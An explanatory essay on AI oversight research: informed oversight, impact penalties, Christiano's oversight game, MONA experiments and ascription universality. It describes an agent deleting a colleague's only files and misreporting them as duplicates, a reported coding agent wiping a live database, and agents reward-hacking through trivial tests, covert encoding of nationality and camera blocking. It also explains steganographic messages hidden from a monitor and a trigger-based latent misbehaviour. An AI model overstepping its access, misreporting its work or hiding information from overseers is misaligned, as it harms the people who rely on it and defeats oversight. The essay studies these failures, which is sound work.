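# Informed oversight and side-effect avoidance for AI agents

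## The two problems and where they come from

Informed oversight and side-effect avoidance are two lines of research in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Both concern agents, which are systems that take actions, such as deleting files or moving boxes, to achieve an objective that someone specified. An agent can do harm that its supervisor does not see, so informed oversight tries to give the supervisor whatever information the agent has about its own actions. An agent can also do harm that its objective does not include, so side-effect avoidance changes the objective, usually by subtracting a penalty when the agent alters the world more than its task requires.

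### Basic terms

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an *agent* as any entity that perceives and acts, which includes people, corporations and thermostats. Research on oversight and side effects mostly uses the word more narrowly, for a system that chooses actions to score well on an objective. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to an action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, adjusting its policy to increase the total reward. An *overseer* is the person or system that evaluates the agent's actions and supplies the reward.

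Because rewards arrive over time, the designer also picks a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ ten points three steps away are worth 7.29 points now. The *value* of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy:

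$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the agent *myopic*.

Many current agents are language models (neural networks that have learned from large amounts of text) that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. An overseer of such an agent can also examine its *chain of thought*, which is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts, and its *activations*, which are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. Saying that a model "knows" something need not imply that it is conscious. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues say that a system has beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and that it has goals if it optimises an objective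 function.

### An agent on a shared server

An invented case shows both problems. A laboratory keeps its data on one shared server whose disk is nearly full. The administrator, who is the overseer, tells a language-model agent to free space overnight. The agent earns one point for every gigabyte free in the morning, and it can read, copy and delete every file. By morning it has freed 900 gigabytes. Of these, 600 came from a folder of microscope images, which the agent describes in its summary as a duplicate of a folder still on the disk. The other 300 came from simulation results belonging to a colleague on leave, who had no other copy.

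In the case of the images, the administrator can't find out whether the folders had the same content. She has a list of deleted file names, the agent's summary and the new figure for free space. Two folders can have the same names and sizes but different content, and nobody can compare them after the deletion. If the agent compared them first, it had the answer when it deleted the files but didn't pass it on to her. If it didn't compare them, she can't tell that from the free-space figure.

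Deleting the simulation results is a different problem, since the summary may list them openly. The reward counts free gigabytes and has no term for whose files they were or whether another copy exists, so deleting the colleague's only copy scores the same as deleting 300 gigabytes of real duplicates.

A similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The agent treated the volume as part of a test environment, but the deletion erased the live database and its newer backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that customers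 lost reservations and new signups. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the model for an explanation, its reply included the sentence "I didn't check if the volume ID was shared across environments."

That sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote it on request after the deletion, and it may not match what the network computed beforehand. Crane himself put more emphasis on the infrastructure, where a single call could destroy a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access tokens worked across environments. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the loss without any progress in either line of research. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* repeats another case from Crane's account, in which a user asked an AI only to find duplicate articles and lost a dissertation,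 applications and personal data. That case resembles the shared-server one, though it is a second-hand anecdote.

### What a stated objective leaves out

The administrator could add a penalty for deleting a colleague's files, but this would address only one kind of side effect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can penalise broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and no designer can list every possible disruption. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei, Olah and colleagues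 also expect side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of the environment may already reflect what people prefer and disruptions tend to move it away from that state.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a system will often change the things its objective omits. If it optimises a function of $n$ variables and the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

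The shared server shows how this can happen. Free space and stored files compete for the same disk. An agent that earns one point per free gigabyte, with no upper limit, scores highest by emptying the disk. It would delete the colleague's files only because they take up space that could earn points.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) turns this intuition into a theorem. It models a world with limited resources in which a person cares about $L$ attributes, but the agent's reward covers only $J < L$ of them. Under stated conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. The paper also shows that the person can gain from the agent when some of these conditions are relaxed.

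*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a related doubt about Russell's claim, which it calls "not immediately obvious". The claim is likely to hold when the agent maximises a variable, driving it to values that would never occur naturally, but it might fail when the variable only has to reach an ordinary value. For example, if an administrator asks for 500 free gigabytes and no more, the agent has no reason to empty the disk.

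A fixed target still gives an agent an incentive to make itself more certain that it has hit the target. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then spends every available resource on making sure that it has made 1,000. Similarly, the agent on the server might free its 500 gigabytes and then lock everybody out so that nobody can fill the space again before morning. I therefore expect a modest target to help only if the agent also does not try to maximise its certainty of hitting it.

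Russell later concluded that giving machines a fixed objective is itself the mistake. *If We Succeed* proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. It reports that such machines will generally disturb things as little as possible when they do not know how much those things are worth. But behaviour is a poor guide to preferences. A machine that watched somebody lose at chess, and assumed that the player was perfectly rational, might well infer that the player wanted to lose.

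### Agents that pursue approval

Another way to handle an incomplete objective is to rely on an overseer's judgment. *Approval-directed agents* estimate how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over, and take the action with the highest estimate. Taylor and colleagues take the name from the researcher Paul Christiano. With this approach, nobody has to list every side effect, such as a broken vase, in advance. The administrator would rate a proposal to delete a colleague's only copy badly, so the agent would choose something else. Taylor and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2009 TAMER framework, in which the learner pursues short-term human approval, as an early example.

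A more recent training method uses the same idea. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, splits the reward for each step into two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improved future prospects. Training picks the action with the highest sum at the current step and ignores later rewards. Suppose the agent on the server could switch off the deletion log at step one and benefit from this at step five. Ordinary training would reinforce step one because of the later benefit. Under MONA, step one receives only its own immediate reward and the administrator's estimate of how much switching off the log improved future prospects. The agent is therefore likely to learn only ways of affecting the future that make sense to the overseer. This reduces reward hacking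 (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward) that takes several steps, but leaves the kind that works within a single step, which *MONA* treats as easier to address.

Approval can fail even on a single step, such as deleting the image folder. The administrator approves of deleting duplicates, but if she cannot tell a real duplicate from a folder that the summary wrongly calls one, she rates both deletions the same. Training on her ratings gives the agent no reason to compare the contents first, and some reason to describe large folders as duplicates. An approval-directed agent does what looks good to its overseer, so it skips good actions that she does not recognise as good and takes bad ones that she mistakes for good.

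Taylor and colleagues argue that choosing an overseer more capable than the agent is not enough to fix this, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. The overseer also needs information, especially the information the agent had when it acted.

### Two research agendas from 2016

Both problems became named research topics in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of five practical problems about accidents in machine learning. They sorted the problems by where things go wrong. "Avoiding negative side effects" falls under cases where the designer wrote down the wrong objective. "Scalable oversight" covers cases where the designer has a good way to evaluate behaviour but using it often is impractical.

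Amodei and colleagues use the running example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers and set aside stray cellphones. Asking everyone in the office whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but the robot cannot do this for every object. A thorough evaluation might take a user several hours, so training relies on signals that are quicker to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues note that such a signal may miss side effects that the thorough evaluation would have penalised. Poor oversight can therefore produce side effects, even though the paper lists the two problems separately.

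The agenda of Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers eight topics, including informed oversight and impact measures. Informed oversight is the problem of training a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Researchers working on impact measures look for a term in the objective that makes a system pursue its goal with minimal side effects. MIRI's researchers distinguished informed oversight from scalable oversight, the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that arises when feedback is hard to obtain. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, and it remains a problem even when feedback is freely available. In the server example, an administrator with unlimited time still could not compare a surviving folder with one that no longer exists.

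The two agendas also set different standards. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments on the systems of the time. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable systems, and they considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. A small experiment can meet the first standard without addressing the second, which matters when interpreting much of the later evidence.

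Both groups built on earlier work. Christiano had written about approval-directed agents and how to oversee them. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and conversations with him inspired some of MIRI's topics. Armstrong and Levinstein had discussed ways to penalise impact in 2015.

### A better judge or a penalty

Informed oversight helps the judge evaluate what the agent did. In the server example, the administrator would learn the result of the agent's comparison of the two image folders, or that the agent never compared them, and could set the reward accordingly. An impact penalty is meant to work even when the judge notices nothing. It might subtract points for every file that nobody can recover. Someone would have to choose which state of the disk to compare against, but the administrator would not need to open the log or remember that her colleague is on leave.

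The penalty is cruder for the same reason. Amodei and colleagues point out that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and that a side effect everybody likes is not a problem. An informed overseer could make that exception, but a general penalty on lost files would penalize the agent even for deleting obsolete temporary files that everybody wanted gone. Better oversight can also fail, because an overseer with all the facts can still overlook the colleague's interests or give them too little weight.

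*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise treats misspecified objectives and gaps in information between people and AI systems as two separate axes of the alignment problem, and adds that they often compound each other. They do in the server example, because until the administrator knows whether the image folder was a duplicate, she cannot tell whether deleting it was the job she asked for or damage that her reward did not include.

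## Why a more capable overseer can still misjudge an agent

The administrator in the server example could not judge the image deletion because the evidence was gone. But an overseer can misjudge an agent's output even when it sees all of it and is much smarter than the agent. Christiano described this problem in 2016 as a game between an agent and its overseer.

### The oversight game

The agent, A, receives an input $x$, such as a request for a novel, and produces an output $y$, the novel. The overseer, B, looks at both and returns a score $B(x,y)$. Training adjusts the agent so that its outputs earn higher scores. The output's actual value to the user is a separate quantity, $U(x,y)$, which nobody can write down as a formula. The designer wants an agent that maximises $U$ as well as its abilities allow, so even a mediocre writer should write the best novel it can.

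The score doesn't have to equal $U$ for this to work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* asks only that $B$ be an efficient estimate of $U$ relative to A, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict where the score will be wrong. One condition that would be enough is

$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(x,y)]$$

for every output $y$ that the agent considers, where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over everything that the agent thinks possible. Suppose the overseer rates each novel 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low at random. These errors cancel out in the agent's expectations, so it still does best by writing the best novel it can. But if the agent knows that one particular output is worth 0 and expects the overseer to give it 0.9, training pushes it towards that output.

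A better-informed overseer seems like a natural way to meet this condition, because an overseer that can work out anything the agent can should also spot any error in the score that the agent spots. Christiano's own proposals relied on this idea. In *iterated amplification*, a slow but capable overseer trains a faster, less capable agent, which then helps to build the next overseer.

A more capable overseer can still misjudge an agent because its advantage is general, while the score concerns one particular output $y$. While choosing $y$, the agent may have noticed facts that the overseer never thinks about. For example, a clumsy forger already knows which of a hundred signatures he forged, but a handwriting expert has to examine them to find out.

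### Plagiarism, a partial Sudoku and a hidden message

Taylor and colleagues use the example of a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human ones. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the person judging its work, it can copy an existing novel and apply a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds nothing. Anyone comparing the two books would see the copying at once, but the judge doesn't know which book to compare with the system's novel.

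Arbital gives a case in which the agent knows something that counts in favor of its answer. The agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions but gives the overseer only some of the numbers. This partial answer is valuable if it belongs to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't fit the agent's numbers, so it can't tell whether the partial answer can be completed.

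In another example from Taylor and colleagues, system A draws pictures of cats and system B must make sure that A is not passing messages to a third system, C. The least significant bits of each pixel barely affect how the picture looks, and in an honest picture they would be random. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages but not to decrypt them, and put the result in those bits. Without C's private key, B has no effective way to tell the encrypted message from random noise, however intelligent B is. B therefore has to give both kinds of picture the same score, so it either rewards pictures that carry messages or fails to reward honest ones.

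The Sudoku is by far the easiest of these to fix. The agent can fill in the remaining squares, and the overseer can quickly check the rows, columns and boxes. The completed grid is a short proof that the answer is good, and the agent gets a higher reward for showing it. No short proof can show that an honest cat picture's random-looking bits conceal nothing. A dishonest picture does have a short proof that it is bad, which consists of the hidden message and the way the agent encrypted it. Plagiarism works the same way. The title of the copied book would prove that a novel was plagiarized, but an agent that knows the title loses reward by giving it, and an original novel has no comparable proof that it is original.

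Real tasks usually have many arguments on both sides, and a comment on the Arbital page frames the problem as how to get the agent to reveal the negative ones. For the cat pictures, the overseer could reward A for generating the bits by a provably random process. According to the Arbital page, this remedy probably doesn't extend much beyond such cases. It would not help with the novel. If the overseer asks the agent to report on its own output, the incentive just described still applies, because the most important reports would lower the agent's reward.

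### A shortcut that costs one query

An invented puzzle quantifies this gap. The agent and the overseer share a function $O$ that turns any bit string into a scrambled 200-bit string. Each query gives the output for one input, and neither can run the function backwards. The task $x$ is a 20-bit string, and a 200-bit answer $y$ passes if the first 20 bits of $O(y)$ match $x$. An honest agent tries strings until one passes. Each has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of passing, so the search takes about a million queries.

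Now suppose the function has a flaw that both sides know about. Any $y = O(zxx)$ passes, where $zxx$ is a 160-bit string $z$ followed by two copies of $x$. The agent can pick a random $z$, make a single query and submit the result. The user considers this cheating, so $U$ is 1 for an answer found by search and 0 for one found by the shortcut.

The overseer can confirm with one query that $y$ passes, but honest and dishonest answers both pass. To expose the shortcut by brute force, it would have to try about $2^{160}$ values of $z$ (roughly $1.5 \times 10^{48}$). An overseer with a million times the honest agent's budget could make about $2^{40}$ queries, enough to cover one part in $2^{120}$ of those values. It knows the function, the flaw and the task as well as the agent does, and lacks only the $z$ that the agent picked.

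If the agent disclosed $z$, one query would confirm the cheat and the agent's score would fall from 1 to 0. An honest agent can't prove that no such $z$ exists for its answer, although the odds of hitting one by accident are only about one in a million. The overseer must therefore reward both kinds of answer or neither. If it rewards both and queries take the agent any effort, the agent does better by cheating.

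If the only problem with feedback is that it takes a lot of resources, as in scalable oversight, a designer can use it sparingly. Christiano considered it acceptable for an overseer to use ten times the resources of the agent if it has to evaluate fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. In the puzzle, the overseer could not tell the honest answers from the shortcuts even if scoring every answer took no resources.

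### Whether anybody has to solve it

Christiano argued that developers can't simply avoid the problem if reinforcement learning turns out to be the strongest way to train an agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning produces the most capable agents. It searches for network parameters that earn reward, and along the way the agent picks up knowledge about the world that helps it to earn more.
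2. It trains the agent to do well according to $B$, because nobody can supply $U$ directly.
3. When the agent knows something about an output that the overseer doesn't, it can sometimes predict that $B$ will be too high. Training then favours outputs that exploit the error.
4. Developers who give up reinforcement learning for this reason end up with weaker agents than those who keep using it.

Anyone who wants safe agents to match the best unsafe ones therefore needs an overseer that knows what the agent knows. Christiano gave the example of an AI that protects its user from attack. The user gives a high reward whenever no attack seems to have taken place, so the AI searches for actions that will make the user believe this, such as disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The overseer could study the same training data as the agent, but it might not learn everything the agent did.

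The second and third premises are hard to dispute after the examples above. The argument depends more on the first, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano at length about the proposal, doubted it. He said people choose reinforcement learning over imitation because nobody can demonstrate the task, rating an answer takes less effort than demonstrating one, or they want to outperform the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply if the overseer was already more capable than the agent. The designer could instead have the overseer do the task and train the agent to copy it.

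Christiano accepted that nobody needs to worry about reinforcement learning if it adds nothing, but he thought some form of informed oversight would still be necessary because a network trained by imitation might develop harmful reasoning of its own. It may also be easier for an agent to find an action the overseer approves of than to act as the overseer would have. *MONA* describes language-model systems as increasingly trained by reinforcement learning over many steps, though this doesn't establish that no safer method could catch up.

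### Approving only what the overseer understands

Dai's simplest objection was that the overseer could avoid being fooled by giving a low score to any action when it can't see why the action is good. The agent would then do no better than the overseer, but under iterated amplification the next overseer would be more capable, so this limit might be temporary.

Christiano replied that this gives up too much. Some actions work reliably even though it is very hard to discover why, and he suspected that people rely on such regularities all the time. An agent that may act only on reasons its overseer understands can never use them. Amplification may not solve this, because by the time the overseer understands why one action works, the agent will have found more sophisticated actions that the overseer doesn't yet understand. A competitor whose agent isn't restricted this way would get better results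 throughout.

Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't just observe that the action works and approve of it for that reason. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, because an action that seems to have worked may have failed in a way that only the agent knows about, as when the AI in the security example disables the alarm. He also doubted that "understood" actions form a clear category. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer can't rule out that there are some it didn't foresee.

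Christiano thought an overseer who made all the decisions itself would be safer, because somebody who works out a sophisticated plan generally understands why it works, unless they found it by luck or a very powerful search. Dai's counterexample was a person with an imperfect detector of network attacks who tries various defences. One of them happens to confuse the detector, which then reports no attacks, so the person concludes that the defence works and uses it more. This is much the same mistake that an overseer can make when judging an agent, although no agent with hidden knowledge is involved.

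I think Dai's example shows that understanding comes in degrees for the overseer too, and that no approval rule can prevent every bad surprise. The example doesn't resolve Christiano's main worry, because the person with the detector found the error by chance while trying a few things, whereas training an agent on the detector's reports amounts to a systematic search for such errors.

### A method that accepts some of the cost

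MONA, the training method that rewards each step separately, comes close to Dai's suggestion. *MONA* describes scalable oversight as a way to widen the range of strategies that human experts can understand, and its own method as a way to keep the agent within that range. The approval that the overseer adds to each step's immediate reward has to be a forecast. If the overseer instead scores the outcome after seeing it, the agent can again earn approval for results that only look good.

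Under MONA, later rewards don't count, so an action can benefit the agent only through the state it produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval for that step. The agent can therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about the step itself.

The plagiarised novel gets its score as soon as the agent hands it in, so MONA does nothing to discourage the plagiarism. But if the message hidden in a cat picture brings a benefit only later, when another system reads it, MONA doesn't pass that benefit back to the step that hid the message. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to hide the message, even though the overseer can't see it.

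Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three small environments, each built so that cheating takes more than one step. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same reward signals for both. In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score.

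Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both receive full marks, worth 0.1. The total is then 0.7 if the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and 1.1 if it passes all the trivial ones (these pass rates are invented). Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA compares the two kinds of test on the first step alone, where both earn 0.1, so it does not favor the trivial ones.

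After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. For the same task, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The setting was somewhat artificial because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

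The second environment is close to the hidden-message example. The model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one $-1$, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

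$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinary agents exceeded this ceiling by encoding nationality in the tone of their summaries, although a monitor found almost no references to it. The data favoured Welsh applicants, and a summary presented the same finances more kindly for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

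In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results barely changed. The model was apparently reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The loan result is therefore good evidence that a short horizon removes the incentive to hide information for later use, but it is little help in judging how much the monitor's approval contributed.

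The third environment, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box first, then push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought it closer to the horizons at which agents cheat.

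### Where the approval comes from

The results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed model picked up the hint. *MONA* warns that a prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice the hint, correctly forecast a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the cheat without knowing why the forecast was high.

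The paper orders such methods from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task itself. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expect that predicting how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task will often work better, since judging a plan is easier than producing one. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and scores the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

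This probably gives up some performance. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder and realized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated moves by how promising they looked would probably have rated it poorly, and Christiano did not want to lose actions of this kind.

The loss need not be total, however. If the approval equals the long-run value that an expert would achieve after each step, the paper proves that MONA's agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. If the approval reflects perfect foresight, the agent matches the best possible one. So MONA does not limit the agent to the overseer's performance, whereas Dai's rule seemed to. But these proofs assume forecasts that a real overseer may not be able to make. The researchers considered the risks from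 the systems of early 2025 limited, so they advised against using MONA on them and recommended better monitoring first.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the ideal approval with something closer to a real overseer. Heath first checked the data released with the original experiment. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

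This was a small pilot, mostly with one run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The classifiers may have kept the agent from cheating, or they may have been too weak to teach it anything. Only longer training runs could distinguish between these explanations.

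## What the overseer would have to know

MONA keeps an agent within the range of strategies that its overseer can evaluate in advance. Christiano wanted an overseer that could safely reward strategies outside that range. In 2019 he proposed that such an overseer's beliefs should be better than any beliefs an observer could reasonably attribute to the agent. He called this property *ascription universality*, choosing an awkward name partly to signal that the definition was preliminary.

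### What a computation believes

To find out what the overseer believes, somebody asks it a question in ordinary language and takes the answer at face value. This doesn't work for the agent, which may be unable or unwilling to answer. If the agent on the shared server compared the two image folders and kept quiet about the result, it still has the information. Christiano therefore described several ways to ascribe beliefs to an arbitrary computation, such as a program or a neural network:

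- An observer can put questions to it in some suitable code and treat the outputs as its beliefs.
- An observer can assume that it has a goal and work out what it must believe for its behaviour to make sense. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves show which lines of play it expects to lose.
- An observer can ask which facts its output depends on. Suppose a program returns 1 for the prime number 113,327 but would have returned 0 if the number had been composite. The program then "knows" that the number is prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this precise, since it involves imagining that a mathematical fact is false.
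- An observer can look at one component, or at behaviour under one condition. A system that answers differently in Spanish and English might get two sets of beliefs.

These methods can give conflicting results. Christiano didn't try to pick the correct one, and instead required the overseer to do better than every reasonable one. He left "reasonable" informal, but the main idea is that the method of ascribing knowledge shouldn't do the difficult reasoning itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing this has supplied the mathematics themselves.

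### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Christiano defined "better" in terms of trust, rather than requiring the overseer to be closer to the truth on every question. That requirement would be too strict, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. For example, someone who sees an overcast sky will raise her estimate of the chance of rain, but if the day stays dry, her earlier estimate was more accurate.

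Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the expectations of the person who judges the two systems, $\mathbb{E}^1$ those of the overseer, and $\mathbb{E}^2$ those ascribed to the agent. Each assigns an estimate to every uncertain quantity $X$. For example, $X$ could be 1 if the image folders were duplicates and 0 if they weren't. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right]$$

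for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$. Here $\Phi$ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and "nice" roughly means that it concerns only finitely many of their estimates. In words, whatever the judge learns about what the overseer and the agent believe, her best estimate of $X$ equals what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be.

Suppose the administrator learns that the overseer gives a probability of 0.9 that the folders were duplicates, while the agent gives 0.2. If the overseer dominates the agent, she should settle on 0.9. That makes sense only if she thinks the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the agent to 0.2. If the agent's low figure still worries her, because the agent might have compared the files and the overseer might not know the result, the overseer does not dominate the agent. The definition also requires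 her to replace her own earlier opinion with the overseer's.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since somebody can always build a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore let the overseer vary with the computation $C$ it supervises and wrote it as $A[C]$. Ideally $A[C]$ is only slightly more powerful than $C$.

In the idealised version, $A[C]$ depends only on how complex $C$ is. It could be a debate in which two perfect debaters argue before a human judge, with more rounds when $C$ is more complex. Real debaters can't search perfectly for the best argument, so in the practical version the overseer can also use $C$ as a hint. For instance, the debaters might train alongside the agent's neural network, with access to its weights and activations throughout. Christiano didn't expect any practical version to work unless the corresponding idealised version did, and he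 thought all his practical candidates needed additional mechanisms.

### From trust to a safe reward

Suppose that an overseer of this kind exists and that it rewards each action $a$ with its own estimate of the action's true value, so that $r(a) = \mathbb{E}^1[U(a)]$. The agent chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$. Christiano's argument that this is the right choice then goes as follows:

1. The agent picks the action with the higher reward, so $r(a_1) > r(a_2)$.
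2. The overseer therefore expects $a_1$ to be more valuable, which means that $\mathbb{E}^1[U(a_1) - U(a_2)] > 0$.
3. Let $X$ be the difference $U(a_1) - U(a_2)$ and let $\Phi$ be the fact stated in step 2. By dominance, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi] > 0$.

So the judge also expects $a_1$ to be better. In the plagiarised novel case, if the agent knows which book it copied, the overseer knows too and lowers the reward. Arbital's condition was that the agent shouldn't be able to predict where the score is wrong, and dominance gives a reason to believe that this condition holds. If the agent could predict an error in the score, learning its prediction would move the judge's estimate away from the overseer's, which the definition of dominance rules out.

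The argument needs other assumptions besides dominance. The reward has to be the overseer's sincere estimate of $U$, so the overseer must care about what the user cares about. The overseer also has to produce this estimate every time training calls for one. The conclusion only ranks the actions the agent chose between, so even the best of them may be unacceptable.

The most questionable assumption is in step 1. Training makes an agent pick high-reward actions in the situations it meets during training, but the argument works only if the agent keeps doing so in new situations, where the overseer may no longer be present. For example, an agent could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes that is far too hard to factor during training. This agent would earn full reward throughout training and then might do anything. An overseer that knows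 everything the agent currently knows wouldn't necessarily find the problem, since the agent doesn't yet "know" that it will misbehave.

As a remedy, Christiano proposed a second system, an adversary that looks for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably. The adversary could specify "a world in which the agent has seen the factors" without finding the factors itself. But it would need tools for working out how the agent would respond to a situation that nobody can present to it. Ascription universality therefore addresses whether the reward is right, but not whether the agent has learned to pursue it in every situation.

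### Whose trust counts

Dominance depends on who is judging. If the judge knows some fact, the overseer must know it too, or the judge would sometimes have reason to overrule the overseer. Christiano pointed out that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google might correctly conclude, from their perspective, that an AI serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

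The judge's trust in the overseer must survive any information about what the overseer and the agent believe, so an ignorant judge cannot make just any overseer pass. If the agent has designed a computer with a hidden backdoor, she must expect the overseer to know about the backdoor whenever it would work. But $\Phi$ covers only those two sets of beliefs, so it will not reveal a relevant fact about the world that she and both systems lack.

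Christiano accepted this limit. People worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, and he thought a method that removed those reasons would deal with the problem that motivated the work, even if something bad could still happen. This is a reasonable standard for deciding what to build. He also hoped somebody would find a definition that didn't depend on the judge, probably through a better account of justified belief, but noted that philosophers had long worked on similar problems without finding one.

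### Beliefs that vanish in training

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected to ascribing beliefs only to the finished agent. If a system secretly searches for ways to deceive its programmers, an observer who looks at the search can ascribe beliefs to the system that it doesn't state, so a universal overseer has to know them. A lookup table that matches the system's output for every input would deceive people in exactly the same cases, but without searching for anything. Somebody who examines only the table's internal workings would find no hidden beliefs and might wrongly conclude that it is honest.

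Although nobody expects real agents to be enormous tables, training can do a search and leave only its results in the network, especially when a powerful system trains a smaller one to copy it. On the shared server, training might try out many descriptions of deleted folders and keep those that earned the most reward. The finished agent could then routinely call large folders duplicates without ever representing that the administrator can't check.

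The definition can cover such cases if it also counts the beliefs of whatever produced the agent. Christiano had already suggested applying universality to a whole process, including any selection among computations. Hubinger thought this would repair the definition but make it much harder to satisfy in practice. Researchers who could read everything inside the finished network might still have no guarantee, because they would need to make the training process equally transparent too. It also isn't obvious what they would find there, since an ordinary training algorithm only records that one description scored better than another, which is very different from believing that a description is false.

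### Knowing what the model knows

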